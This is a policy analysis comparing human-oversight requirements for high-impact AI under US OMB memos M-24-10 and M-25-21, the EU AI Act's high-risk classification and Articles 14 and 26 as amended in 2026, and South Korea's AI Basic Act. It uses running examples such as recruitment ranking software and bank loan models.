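A pilot is exempt from the minimum practices if it is limited in scale and duration, the chief AI officer has certified it, and the agency tracks that certification centrally. The agency must still apply those practices where practicable and, where possible, let people opt in and out with enough notice to make an informed choice. OMB does not cap the number of people in a pilot or its length, so a pilot that decides real claims can affect many people before the full rules apply.

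If a system remains classified as high-impact, the chief AI officer can waive one or more requirements. The officer must find in writing, based on a risk assessment of the specific system and context, that meeting the requirement would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer can't delegate the decision and must recertify the waiver every year and report it to OMB within 30 days. The agency also publishes a summary. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* presents this public disclosure as new, but M-24-10 already required it.

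Waiving one requirement is therefore harder than declaring that the whole system isn't high-impact, which takes only an official's written notice. An agency that finds the appeals requirement inconvenient has an incentive to argue that the system's output isn't the "principal basis" for a decision instead of seeking a waiver.

Agencies can also write waivers into their own policies. FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security's new directive lets its chief AI officer waive any of the directive's requirements, even a prohibition on a particular use. OMB's conditions should still apply to the minimum practices, because a department can't relax a policy that binds it, but they might not apply to stricter rules the department has added itself.

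Under M-25-21, agencies had 365 days from 3 April 2025 to document that they were following the minimum practices. If a high-impact use doesn't comply, the agency must safely stop using the AI functionality, though it can keep the rest of the computer system. OMB can ask for evidence in its periodic reviews, but the memo sets no fines. It also creates no rights for the public, so a claimant who gets no human review can't sue on the basis of the memo alone.

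### The same benefits system under both memos

A program that recommends whether to approve a disability claim was rights-impacting under M-24-10 and is high-impact under M-25-21, but the claimant's position has changed.

| | M-24-10 | M-25-21 |
|---|---|---|
| Who could take it out of the class | The chief AI officer, after a risk assessment | An appropriate official, by written notice |
| Human oversight | The agency identifies decisions the AI can't make without more of it | Oversight suitable for high-impact uses |
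| Telling the claimant about an AI-related refusal | Required, consistent with other law | No equivalent |
| Human review of an appeal | Required where practicable | Required when appropriate |
| Opting out in favour of a human | Required where practicable, with exceptions such as fraud detection | Only in pilots, when possible |

The loss of notice probably matters most. A claimant can still appeal, but may not know that software recommended the refusal, and so may not think to challenge its data or reasoning. However, merging the classes extended the duties to provide human review and appeals, when appropriate, to systems that had been classed only as safety-impacting. Those duties had previously applied only to rights-impacting AI.

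Some other systems are now less certain to be classified as high-impact. Brookings notes that the new list omits election infrastructure and copying a person's likeness without consent. It also omits detecting student cheating and recommending child custody arrangements. These uses can still meet the definition, but an agency that decides they don't no longer has to rebut a presumption that they do. The definition also no longer includes environmental damage, so software that controls a federal plant's emissions now qualifies only if it affects something else the definition covers, such as human health.

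### Later guidance and private companies

M-25-21 still sets the test in December 2026. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memo about the large language models that agencies buy, refers agencies back to M-25-21's requirements and does not redefine high-impact AI. The new documents mostly affect purchasing. Under a companion memo, M-25-22, agencies should determine at the start of a purchase whether it involves high-impact AI, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*. However, FAS, a science policy organisation, has found that agencies and vendors can struggle to tell at what stage of a purchase to assess risks.

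None of these policies binds private companies in their own use of AI. A bank, a private hospital or the recruitment firm need not follow M-25-21 when working for itself or for private clients. If the firm ranked applicants for a federal agency, the memo could cover the software, because it applies to AI used on an agency's behalf. The agency would still be the one responsible for complying, and it would have to use its contract to make the firm cooperate.

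## The EU AI Act: deciding what is high-risk

Current US policy depends on how far a federal agency relies on AI for a decision. The EU AI Act starts from the purpose for which a provider supplies a system, and it covers private companies as well as public bodies. Only high-risk systems need human oversight under the Act, so a provider has to classify its system before it knows whether Article 14 applies. It can do so by answering six questions:

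1. Is it an AI system that the Act covers? If not, the Act doesn't apply.
2. Does it involve a practice that Article 5 prohibits? If so, nobody may sell or use it for that purpose.
3. Is it a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that must have a third-party assessment? If so, it is high-risk under Article 6(1).
4. Does its intended purpose include a use listed in Annex III? If not, and the answer to question 3 was also no, it isn't high-risk.
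5. Does it meet one of the four conditions in Article 6(3)? If not, the Annex III use makes it high-risk.
6. Does it profile people? If so, it stays high-risk even if it meets a condition.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives the most detailed guidance on these questions. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

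### Systems outside the Act and prohibited practices

Software that only adds up points under rules a person wrote probably isn't AI under the Act's definition. The Act also excludes AI exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, AI developed solely for scientific research, and individuals' use of AI in their private lives (full text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

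The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine practices that Article 5 bans, including social scoring, untargeted scraping of facial images, and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. The newest ban, on AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, took effect on 2 December 2026.

Human oversight generally doesn't make a banned practice lawful. An employer can't use AI to read its staff's emotions during meetings, even if a manager checks each result. If the purpose is medical or safety-related, the ban doesn't apply and the system is high-risk instead. Crime prediction is a partial exception. Police may not use AI to predict, based solely on a profile, that someone will offend, but the ban doesn't cover AI that supports a human assessment already based on objective facts linked to a crime.

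### AI in regulated products

Annex I lists product-safety laws covering toys, lifts, medical devices, gas appliances, cars, aircraft and other products. AI is high-risk by this route if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of such a product, and the law requires a third party to assess the product. This applies whether the AI is built into the product or supplied separately, for example as a software update. Many smart home appliances are not high-risk by this route because they don't meet both conditions.

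AI can be a safety component because its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or because its failure would endanger people or property. The European Commission gives the example of AI that makes a household gas appliance burn more efficiently. Saving energy isn't a safety purpose, but the AI is still a safety component if its failure could cause a fire or a build-up of carbon monoxide. AI that schedules the heating isn't a safety component if the worst result of a failure is a cold room or a larger bill.

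*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, narrowed this test in July 2026. AI that a company uses solely for non-safety aspects of things like user assistance, convenience or performance no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. That exception keeps most of the dangerous systems in scope, so the change may have a limited effect. It might matter where only property is at risk, because the general definition still mentions property but the exception doesn't. The maker of an efficiency tool that could at worst flood an empty cellar can now argue that the tool is out of scope. A product also no longer qualifies if it needs a third-party assessment only because of risks unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference.

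Article 14 doesn't apply directly to every high-risk system. Most of the Act doesn't apply directly to products covered by the laws in Section B of Annex I, such as cars and aircraft, and the EU has to add matching requirements to those laws instead. The 2026 regulation moved machinery into Section B, so Article 14 won't apply directly to AI that stops a factory robot when a worker comes too close. The Commission must add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect those in the Act, and they must apply by 2 August 2028.

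### The uses listed in Annex III

Most of the systems that people worry about in hiring, lending or policing qualify as high-risk under Annex III, which lists specific uses in each of eight areas.

| Area | Listed uses, in brief |
|---|---|
| Biometrics | Remote identification; sorting people by sensitive attributes; emotion recognition |
| Critical infrastructure | Safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity |
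| Education and vocational training | Admission; evaluating learning; assessing the level of education someone should get; detecting cheating |
| Employment | Recruitment and selection; decisions on promotion, dismissal and terms of work; allocating tasks by behaviour or traits; monitoring performance |
| Essential services | Eligibility for public benefits; credit scoring; risk and pricing in life and health insurance; emergency calls and dispatch |
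| Law enforcement | Risk of becoming a victim; polygraphs; reliability of evidence; risk of offending; profiling in investigations |
| Migration, asylum and borders | Polygraphs; risk assessment of travellers and migrants; examining applications; identifying people, except by checking travel documents |
| Justice and democracy | Helping courts research and apply the law; similar uses in dispute resolution; influencing elections or voting |

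A system has to match one of the listed uses, not just fall in the same area. Software that timetables lessons, for example, is used in education but isn't covered by the list, because it doesn't decide admissions, grade anyone or watch for cheating. The list is closed, unlike the one in M-25-21, but the Commission has to review it every year and can add or remove uses if certain conditions are met.

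Small differences in wording can decide whether a system is high-risk. The list covers credit scoring only for natural persons, so a tool that assesses companies from their balance sheets isn't covered, even if an owner personally backs the loan. According to the European Commission, an accounting firm that uses AI to meet its legal duty to detect money laundering is acting for itself, so the tool isn't a law enforcement system. The answer could be different if the police had delegated the work to the firm.

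Listing a use in Annex III doesn't make it lawful. A border agency that wants to use an AI polygraph still needs a legal basis in other law.

### Intended purpose and general-purpose tools

The provider sets a system's intended purpose through its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. The provider also decides whether the system is high-risk, under the supervision of national market surveillance authorities. This decision is easy for the company that wrote the recruitment firm's ranking software, because the Commission names CV-sorting software as an example of high-risk AI.

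General-purpose tools are harder to classify. If a provider markets a chatbot as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat those uses as part of the chatbot's intended purpose, particularly if they are feasible and foreseeable. Forbidding use for recruitment in the terms of service wouldn't help if the provider's website showed the chatbot picking job candidates.

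Suppose the provider has properly excluded recruitment, but the firm pastes applicants' CVs into the chatbot anyway and asks for a ranking. By changing the chatbot's intended purpose, the firm could become the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25. It would then have to meet Article 14's design requirements for a model it didn't build and may not be able to inspect. The 2026 regulation requires the original provider to help with documentation and technical access, unless that provider clearly specified that its system must not become high-risk. The firm would be safer buying a tool that its maker designed for recruitment.

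### The four conditions that take a system out

A provider can exempt an Annex III system from high-risk classification if the system meets any one of the four conditions in Article 6(3). This option isn't available for AI that is high-risk as a product or safety component. The examples below come from the draft guidelines.

| Condition | Could qualify | Wouldn't qualify |
|---|---|---|
| (a) It performs a narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Scoring documents, or labelling them "useful" and "less useful" |
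| (b) It improves the result of a completed human activity | Flagging contradictions in finished work | Proposing a substantially different decision |
| (c) It detects patterns in past decisions or deviations from them, and doesn't replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review | Comparing finished benefit checks with earlier ones for quality control | Deriving criteria from past decisions and proposing a new assessment |
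| (d) It performs a preparatory task for an assessment | Giving an official the relevant legal provisions | Recommending an outcome in the case |

According to the Commission, these conditions are exhaustive and providers should interpret them narrowly, so a provider can't exempt a system by arguing that it is safe for some other reason. For example, software that grades exams with almost no errors is still high-risk, because accuracy isn't one of the conditions. A provider also can't avoid this classification by splitting a system into small parts. If several components together materially influence a decision about someone, the Commission would assess them as one system, and it takes the same approach to AI agents that work together.

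A provider also can't make a system low-risk by requiring someone to check its output. The Commission expressly rejects this idea, and under the Act the check is part of how a high-risk system complies. Human involvement can, however, help to show that a task is procedural or preparatory, or that the system only refines work a person has finished.

Condition (c) gives the reviewer the largest role. A system may flag that an official's decision differs from earlier ones, but the result may change only after a meaningful human review that also considers what the official originally took into account. Simply accepting every flag would not count as meaningful review.

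A system that profiles people remains high-risk even if it meets one of the four conditions. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their performance at work, reliability or likely behaviour. Sorting people by age or height isn't necessarily profiling, because it needn't involve a judgment or prediction. The rule applies even if the system profiles someone other than the person it is meant to help assess. In one of the Commission's examples, a company uses AI to find inconsistent hiring decisions. This could satisfy condition (c), but the system remains high-risk because it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics.

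The recruitment firm's ranking software doesn't qualify under any of the conditions because it scores applicants before any person has assessed them, evaluates individual cases, and profiles people. A separate tool that only converted CVs into a standard format might qualify under condition (a), as long as it didn't feed into the ranking.

A provider that relies on Article 6(3) must document its assessment before the system goes on the market and register the system in an EU database. The assessment should describe the system's intended purpose and explain why it falls under Annex III, which Article 6(3) condition it meets and why, and why it doesn't profile anyone. The 2026 regulation shortened the registration entry, which no longer has to summarize the provider's grounds. Outsiders can still see which condition a provider relied on but will find it harder to judge whether the claim is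 sound. Authorities can ask for the full assessment and fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules. Before buying a tool whose maker claims it isn't high-risk, a deployer should look it up in the database.

### What Article 14 requires of the provider

High-risk systems must meet requirements including risk management, data quality, record-keeping, accuracy and human oversight. The human oversight requirement has five paragraphs.

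Paragraph 1 requires the system to be designed, with suitable interface tools, so that people can oversee it effectively for as long as it is in use. A provider that adds oversight instructions to a finished product may therefore fail this requirement if nobody has a practical way to follow them.

Under paragraph 2, human oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, in both intended use and foreseeable misuse. For the ranking software, foreseeable misuse might include a busy recruiter rejecting everyone below a certain score without opening their applications. Oversight is especially important for risks that remain after the provider has met the other requirements, but it does not replace good data or testing.

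Paragraph 3 contains the proportionality rule and lets the provider build some oversight measures into the system and leave others to the deployer. For example, the provider could build in an on-screen warning and leave the deployer to require that two recruiters read borderline applications.

Paragraph 4 contains the five abilities that an overseer must have, "as appropriate and proportionate". It leaves the means to the provider, which for the ranking software might include the following:

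- For understanding and monitoring the system, instructions that explain its weakness with foreign qualifications, and a chart showing any sudden change in who gets shortlisted.
- For awareness of automation bias, a screen that shows the application before the score.
- For interpreting the output, an explanation of what a score of 70 means and which factors produced it.
- For disregarding or overriding the output, a control that lets a recruiter move a candidate up and keeps the change when the software next runs.
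- For intervening or stopping, a switch that turns off the ranking and leaves all the applications in the order they arrived.

Paragraph 5 adds the two-person check for remote biometric identification. Both people need competence, training and authority. If data protection law allowed a shopping centre to scan faces for people it had banned, the software could produce matches without anyone's approval, but two people would have to confirm a match before guards removed anyone.

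Many familiar uses of face recognition don't count as remote identification. An airport gate that compares a traveller's face with their passport photo only verifies identity, according to the draft guidelines. The gate would be doing remote identification if it also checked the face against a criminal database. Software that follows a person through a station by their red scarf doesn't use biometric data.

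EU or national law can waive the two-person check for police, migration, border and asylum work. This may remove the safeguard where mistakes are most serious, since a false match can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry. The rest of Article 14 still applies.

### What Article 26 requires of the deployer

Article 14 makes oversight possible, and Article 26 requires the deployer to assign it to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Authority is probably the hardest of these to provide. For example, a junior recruiter who understands the software can't oversee it if only a director may depart from its ranking of candidates.

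The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. It must keep any system logs it controls for at least six months. Before using high-risk AI on workers, employers must tell the workers and their representatives. A deployer that uses an Annex III system to make or support decisions about people must tell those people.

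Under Article 26, police who use AI to identify a suspect from recorded footage also may not rely solely on the match to make a decision with adverse legal effects on someone. This applies even where national law has waived the two-person check.

The Act leaves deployers free to organise their own staff. Apart from the two-person check for remote biometric identification, neither article specifies how many people should oversee a system or how many outputs they should check. The articles also do not give a rejected applicant the right to have a person reconsider the decision. A firm deciding whether monthly sampling is enough has to start from the provider's instructions and its own view of what is proportionate.

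### Duties for systems that aren't high-risk

Some of the Act's duties reach well beyond high-risk AI, but none of them is a duty of human oversight.

| Duty | Who has it |
|---|---|
| Avoid the prohibited practices | Anyone who supplies or uses AI within the Act's scope |
| Support staff in developing AI literacy | Providers and deployers of any AI system |
| Tell people they are dealing with AI, and mark synthetic content | Providers of systems such as chatbots and image generators |
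| Disclose deepfakes, and the use of emotion recognition or biometric categorisation | Deployers |
| Document and register an Article 6(3) exemption | Providers that rely on one |
| Document general-purpose models and, for the most capable, manage their risks | Providers of those models |

The literacy duty comes closest, because people who understand a system are better able to question it, but the 2026 regulation weakened it. Organisations must now take measures to support AI literacy but needn't guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. Article 26 still requires overseers of high-risk systems to be competent and trained.

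The disclosure rules also encourage some human review. Publishers must disclose when text on matters of public interest is AI-generated, unless it has undergone either human review or editorial control and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. They can also skip the review and label the text.

An organisation whose system isn't high-risk may still need human involvement under other EU law, such as the data protection rules on automated decisions.

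### What the 2026 regulation changed and left alone

The 2026 regulation delayed the high-risk duties by 16 months for Annex III uses, to 2 December 2027, and by a year for AI in regulated products, to 2 August 2028.

It also moved the cut-off date for exempting systems already on the market. The high-risk rules apply to a system marketed before the cut-off only if its design changes significantly after that date. The cut-off was 2 August 2026 for both groups, and is now 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for products. According to the recitals, one unit lawfully supplied before the cut-off is enough to exempt every later unit of the same type and model.

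If the ranking software's maker sells its first copy in November 2027, it could go on selling the same version to new customers for years, and neither it nor the recruitment firm would have to meet the high-risk requirements. Software changes often, so many systems will probably lose this exemption eventually. But the maker has a reason to put off any major redesign, including one that would make the software easier to oversee. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

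The regulation didn't change the Annex III list, the four conditions in Article 6(3), the profiling rule or the wording of Articles 14 and 26. According to the law firm Steptoe, it also didn't suspend duties already in effect, such as the existing bans and the rules for general-purpose models.

Article 14 could apply to fewer products in future. The Commission can now limit specific requirements, including the one on oversight, where a product law in Section A of Annex I already gives equal or better protection. It must adopt the detailed rules by 2 August 2027. (Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the year as 2028, but the regulation has 2027.) A maker of AI medical devices should therefore check those rules before designing its oversight measures around Article 14 alone.

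### The guidelines and the oversight standard

The Commission was due to issue its classification guidelines by 2 February 2026 but published only a draft, on 19 May. Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, and the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded both report that the Commission extended the consultation from 23 June to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of the year. As of early December, the draft still seems to be the latest version. It predates the July changes to the Act's rules on safety components, so product makers will also need to consult the amended Act.

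The guidelines cover only classification. Providers are waiting for a harmonised standard on what adequate oversight looks like. Following such a technical standard creates a legal presumption of compliance once the EU has published its reference in the Official Journal. DIN, the German standards body, published the draft on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October. According to DIN's listing, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the draft contains terminology, requirements and guidance for any sector, mainly for organisations that supply AI systems. It may therefore offer deployers less guidance on staffing their own oversight.

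Providers can already use the draft to plan, but it could change and it gives them no presumption of compliance. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), has published a guide to human oversight for use until the standards are ready.

### Whether the delay was justified

The EU's main argument for the delay is that companies would have had to comply before they could do so cheaply or consistently. Standards were late, and many of the national authorities that would supervise the rules were not ready on time. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission asked for the standards in May 2023 and that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management. A company that had built its oversight tools in time for August 2026 might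 have had to rebuild them to match a later standard.

The objection to the delay is that it leaves people affected by these systems without the protection of Articles 14 and 26. An applicant whom the ranking software wrongly rejects in early 2027 will not have that protection, and for systems that reach the market before the new cut-off, the gap could last for years. The EU said its changes should not reduce the level of protection, which is hard to reconcile with the longer exemption for existing systems. Standards also make compliance easier to prove, but they are not legally required for it. Article 14 is already fairly specific, and Spain's guide was available eight months before the original start date.

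The case for delay seems good for the design requirements, because mistakes in them are expensive and hard to fix once a product is on sale. It is weaker for the deployer's duty to appoint an overseer. The recruitment firm doesn't need a European standard to choose an experienced recruiter, train them and let them overrule the software. The EU could have started that duty in August 2026, although some overseers would have had to work with software that gave them little information for judging its output.

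## South Korea's AI Basic Act: the two-step test for high-impact AI

The EU has postponed its oversight duty, but South Korea's has applied since 22 January 2026. Article 34 of the AI Basic Act requires businesses to arrange "human management and supervision" of high-impact AI. A system is high-impact if it operates in an area listed in Article 2(4) and may also significantly affect, or pose a risk to, people's lives, physical safety or fundamental rights.

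The Act gives few details, and not all the rules that supplement it are binding. A presidential decree adds binding requirements. A notice from the Ministry of Science and ICT sets out specific oversight measures, but Article 34 only allows the minister to recommend that businesses follow them. The ministry's guidelines explain the rest and aren't binding. Most of the detail on the second step comes from the guidelines, so a court could interpret that part of the Act differently.

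### Step one: the ten listed areas

The table paraphrases the list in *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), an English translation from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

| Area | What the entry covers |
|---|---|
| Energy | Supplying energy |
| Drinking water | Production processes |
| Healthcare | Setting up and running systems for providing and using health services |
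| Medical devices | Developing and using them, including digital ones |
| Nuclear | Safe management and operation of materials and facilities |
| Criminal investigation | Analysing and using biometric data, such as faces and fingerprints, for investigations or arrests |
| Decisions about individuals | Judgments or evaluations with a significant impact on someone's rights and obligations, such as in hiring and lending |
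| Transport | Main operation and management of vehicles, facilities and systems |
| Public services | Decisions by public bodies that affect the public, such as checking eligibility or collecting charges |
| Schools | Assessing pupils in early childhood, elementary and secondary education |

The government can add areas by decree, but its draft decree added none. The Ministry of Science and ICT's January 2026 guideline on operators' duties (*고영향 인공지능 사업자 책무 가이드라인*) still lists only these ten.

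Several entries name a whole field, whereas the EU's Annex III mostly names particular uses within a field. An electricity company's billing chatbot and its turbine-control software are both arguably part of supplying energy, so the second step has to separate them.

The entry on decisions about individuals causes the most doubt. It already contains a test of effect, and the words "such as" allow for uses other than hiring and lending. At a seminar in Seoul on 16 November 2026, Kang Ji-won, a lawyer at Bae, Kim & Lee, asked whether the entry covers setting insurance premiums, automated investing and personnel decisions after hiring (김, 2026, *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*). The EU's list is clearer for health insurers and employers because it names pricing in life and health insurance, as well as promotion and dismissal.

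### Step two: a significant effect

Under the ministry's draft guidelines, businesses were to look at a system's purpose, functions and context. According to Bae, Kim & Lee's *AI Basic Act Guideline Commentary Series (3)* (2025), they should then weigh how essential the right at stake is and how much the AI raises the risk to it. They could also consider the system's benefits and social acceptability. A provider in the EU has no such option, because none of the four conditions in Article 6(3) of the EU Act concerns benefits.

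The final guidelines set criteria sector by sector. Eichen gives two examples in an article for the privacy association IAPP. For medical devices, high-impact status depends on their classification under South Korea's Digital Medical Products Act. For decisions about individuals, a business should consider whether life or safety is at issue, whether the decision significantly changes the person's rights, and whether the person can recover from the harm. In many sectors, a system is generally not high-impact if a person with proper authority substantively reviews its output and makes the final decision.

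Suppose five organisations apply both steps to their systems:

| System | Step one | Step two | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lender's software that refuses loans by itself | Passes: lending | Refusal can cost someone a home or a business | High-impact |
| Ranking software whose order recruiters nearly always follow | Passes: hiring | A rejected applicant may never get a second look | High-impact |
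| An electricity company's billing chatbot | Arguably passes: energy | Staff can correct a wrong answer | Not high-impact |
| Software that marks university exams | Fails the schools entry, but may be a decision about an individual | A wrong mark could cost someone a degree, though an appeal might fix it | Uncertain |
| Robot dogs that patrol a steelworks | No entry clearly fits | They watch workers but don't directly endanger them | Not high-impact |

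Hyundai Steel deployed robot dogs at its Dangjin plant in 2025, and critics called them a tool for monitoring workers. Lee (2025), in *S. Korea*, reported that the draft decree and guidelines generally left out surveillance technology that doesn't directly harm life or physical safety. That exclusion is hard to reconcile with the Act, which protects fundamental rights as well as physical safety, because constant monitoring can affect privacy without injuring anyone.

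### Asking the ministry to confirm a system's status

According to Eichen, a business must assess whether a system is high-impact, and document that assessment, before deploying it. If the answer is unclear, the business can ask the Minister of Science and ICT to confirm it. The ministry's guideline on duties describes this request as optional, so a business that has already decided its system is high-impact can start complying without it.

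The ministry's answer is administrative guidance and doesn't bind a court. It is still useful to businesses, because the ministry also enforces the Act and would find it awkward to penalise a business for relying on its advice. But a rejected loan applicant who sued the bank could argue that the ministry was wrong.

The ministry's answer is also reliable only if the facts it was based on are accurate and current. If the recruitment firm tells the ministry that a recruiter reads every application, then cuts back to monthly sampling, it shouldn't rely on the earlier reply. The firm should also check which version of the guidelines it used for its own assessment, because the ministry adopted a revised version on 29 January 2026, a week after the first, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and ICT adopted guideline on standards and examples* (2026).

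### What human management and supervision involves

Article 34 makes supervision one of five main duties for high-impact AI, alongside managing risk, explaining results, protecting users and keeping documents. The ministry's notice divides supervision into four tasks. During development, a business should set criteria for when people can intervene and give them a way to stop the system or change what it does. During operation, it should plan regular inspections and provide training. The guideline and Eichen's article show how developers and operators that use AI share these tasks.

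| Task | Developer | AI-using operator |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria for intervention | Decide when a person should step in, and design the system so that people can spot abnormal results | Apply those criteria, and keep the power to pause, restart or disable the system |
| Means of intervention | Build in error detection, diagnostic tools and an emergency stop | Make sure staff can use the diagnostic tools and override the system |
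| Inspections | Plan regular checks for errors and declining performance, and decide who does them | The same |
| Training | Teach AI-using operators how to run the system, what errors to expect and how to respond | Teach users what the system can and can't do |

In the guideline's sample compliance document, a person might step in when the system's confidence falls below a set level, when it reports that it can't reach a judgment, or before a financial transaction of a billion won or more. In another example, an NHS agency uses software to read about 54 million paper prescriptions a month, and people check only those the software reads with low confidence. This combines case-by-case review of a small share of outputs with system-level oversight of the rest.

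The ministry's guideline gives businesses a lot of freedom in staffing. They don't have to watch a system around the clock, and can choose constant or occasional intervention to suit the risk. They also don't have to hire specialists, because existing staff can take on the role if the business has clearly defined when they should intervene and given them the authority to do so immediately.

The notice is less detailed than Article 14 of the EU Act. It doesn't mention automation bias, and it has no equivalent of the two-person check for biometric identification, although South Korea's list covers biometric data in criminal investigations. The decree is stricter than the EU Act in one respect, because the EU Act has no rule that overseers must be publicly named. Under the decree, a business must publish the name and contact details of the person who supervises each high-impact system, at its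 premises or on its website. This gives people someone to contact, but it could also make a junior employee the public face of a system they have little power to change.

Businesses must keep evidence of the measures they have taken for five years. Under the decree, if a developer has already dealt with risk management, explanations and user protection, an AI-using operator that hasn't significantly changed the system's functions counts as having done so too. This doesn't apply to supervision, so the recruitment firm would need its own supervisor however careful the software's developer had been.

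### Fines and the grace period

A business that ignores these rules risks little money, because the maximum fine of 30 million won is probably less than a year's pay for a qualified supervisor. According to Lee, a fine for failing to meet the safety duties would follow an investigation and a corrective order, so the business would normally have a chance to fix the problem first.

The government has also suspended fines for at least a year, as Asia Business Daily reported, so none is likely before late January 2027. The duties already apply, and during the grace period the ministry can still ask for data, inspect businesses and order them to make changes.

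### Who counts as an operator

The duties fall on "AI business operators", which can be companies, individuals or public bodies. These include developers, who develop and provide AI, and AI-using operators, who use a developer's AI to provide AI products or services. Anyone who only receives an AI product or service is a user and has no duty to supervise it.

An AI-using operator also becomes a developer if it changes a system so much that the system is no longer essentially the same. The ministry's guideline gives the example of building a general-purpose model into a high-impact system. If the recruitment firm built its own ranking tool on top of a chatbot model, it would take on the developer's duties, including building in a way to stop the tool. The result would be similar under Article 25 of the EU Act.

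Foreign businesses without a local address must appoint a representative in South Korea if they have annual revenue above 1 trillion won, AI service revenue above 10 billion won, or at least a million daily users in the country. The representative's tasks include asking the ministry to confirm whether a system is high-impact and helping the business meet its duties for high-impact AI.

### Whether a bank "provides" the AI it uses

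At the November seminar, Kang raised a problem with the word "provide". A bank that builds its own model to assess loan applications could argue that it provides customers only with loans and uses the AI internally, so it is neither a developer nor an AI-using operator. If that were right, the bank would have no duty to supervise the model or to tell applicants about it, and people who don't know that AI assessed them are less likely to challenge the result. Kang called for clearer rules to rule out this reading, but didn't claim that such banks are exempt.

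The wording gives the bank a serious argument that it is neither a developer nor an AI-using operator. It may not be a developer, because it hasn't given the model to anyone. It also doesn't clearly meet the definition of an AI-using operator, because no other developer provided the model.

The ministry's explanations suggest otherwise. The guideline defines AI services to include those that use an AI product, which could describe a loan that depends on an AI assessment. According to Eichen, the exclusion for internal use covers experiments, testing and reference, and a model that decides real applications is none of these. The bank's reading would also weaken Article 2(4), which names loan assessments, because the entry would then apply mainly to companies that sell lending software.

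The bank is therefore probably covered, but the guideline doesn't say so definitively. A bank whose loan officers only glance at the score has a stronger argument that it isn't covered, because it could call this "reference". Supervising the model anyway is safer, and a well-run bank would want to do so for its own reasons.

### Whether hospitals and employers are only users

Civil society groups raised a related complaint about the draft decree in November 2025. They argued that it treated hospitals using AI for diagnosis, employers using it to hire and banks using it to assess loans as mere users with no duties to the people affected. If so, the maker of a hiring tool would have to build in an emergency stop, but nobody at the employer would have a legal duty to use it. Article 26 of the EU AI Act would normally give all three an oversight duty once it applies.

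The ministry's guideline partly supports the complaint. It treats both applicants and the client companies' personnel staff as users of Viewinter HR, a video interview system from Genesis Lab. On that view, an employer that buys the system for its own recruitment is a customer, and Genesis Lab is the operator.

But another passage suggests the opposite. In the guideline's questions and answers, a business asks whether it needs a risk management plan if it only bought a system and runs it. The ministry answers that AI-using operators need one too, though they can adopt the developer's measures. A business that runs a purchased system can therefore have duties under the Act, at least if it uses the system to provide a service.

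This distinction probably helps patients more than job applicants. A hospital provides diagnosis as a service, so it can't easily claim to be only a user. The same is true of a bank that uses purchased software to make loans. An employer doesn't provide its applicants with any obvious service, so the complaint is strongest there. The recruitment firm, however, is probably an AI-using operator, because it uses the software to deliver the recruitment service it sells to clients.

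### Too broad or too narrow

Industry groups think the Act covers too much. ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy*, a report from a US technology think tank, objects that the Act's definition of an AI system could include ordinary software, even statistical models in spreadsheets. The report proposes replacing the duties on high-impact AI with measurable performance standards for each sector. CCIA (2025), a technology trade association, argues that the term "AI business operator" is too broad and wants separate duties for developers and deployers.

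Civil society groups think the Act covers too little. APC (2025) lists the narrow high-impact class among the main points of controversy, along with weak penalties and inadequate remedies for people affected. Min, a privacy lawyer, makes a similar case in *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*. Min also argues that the draft decree excused most businesses that use AI, because they would not have to take separate measures if the developer had met its obligations. That claim is overstated for human oversight, since the final decree leaves operators that use AI responsible for supervision and record-keeping.

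The two complaints can both be partly right because they are mostly about different parts of the Act. ITIF's point about spreadsheets has some merit, but it matters little for oversight because a spreadsheet that forecasts ice cream sales might count as AI but would fail both steps of the test and need no supervisor. Critics who call the Act too narrow have a stronger case on oversight, because the exclusion of most surveillance and the doubts about employers affect people the Act was meant to protect.

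CCIA and the civil society groups also agree that the law should be clearer about organisations that use someone else's AI. A proper deployer category could give software companies more certainty and establish that an employer has duties of its own, though the two sides would probably disagree about how heavy those duties should be.

### Bills that would change the high-impact class

Between 22 June and 3 August 2026, members of the National Assembly proposed nine bills to amend the Act, according to 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*. On 7 August, seven were with the Assembly's science and ICT committee and two were still open for public comment.

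The bill that would most directly change the high-impact class comes from Jeon Jong-deok of the Progressive Party and ten colleagues. It would add AI that significantly influences decisions about job placement, work allocation and personnel management, for employees and for others who provide labour. Software that assigns shifts or delivery jobs could then be high-impact, and employers would no longer have to guess whether the current entry covers only hiring. The bill might still not reach employers if they count only as users, because it would extend the list of areas without creating a new category of operator.

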